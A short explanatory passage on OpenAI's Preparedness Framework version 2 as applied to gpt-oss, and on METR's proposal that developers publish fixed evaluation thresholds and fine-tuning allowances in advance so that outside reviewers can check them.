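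Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applied to gpt-oss, leaves more to judgement. As METR quotes it, test results inform the decision, which "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Unlike a fixed buffer, judgement lets developers account for a faulty test, a field missing from pretraining or a recipe that was still improving when they stopped. But a developer who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can always find one that the model satisfies.

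METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Because new tests make this difficult, it proposes a compromise: developers would give updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of testing. Developers could also state their allowance for fine-tuning in advance, including the attacker's budget, the expected headroom and the evidence for it. Others could later check the estimate against what people achieved with the published weights.
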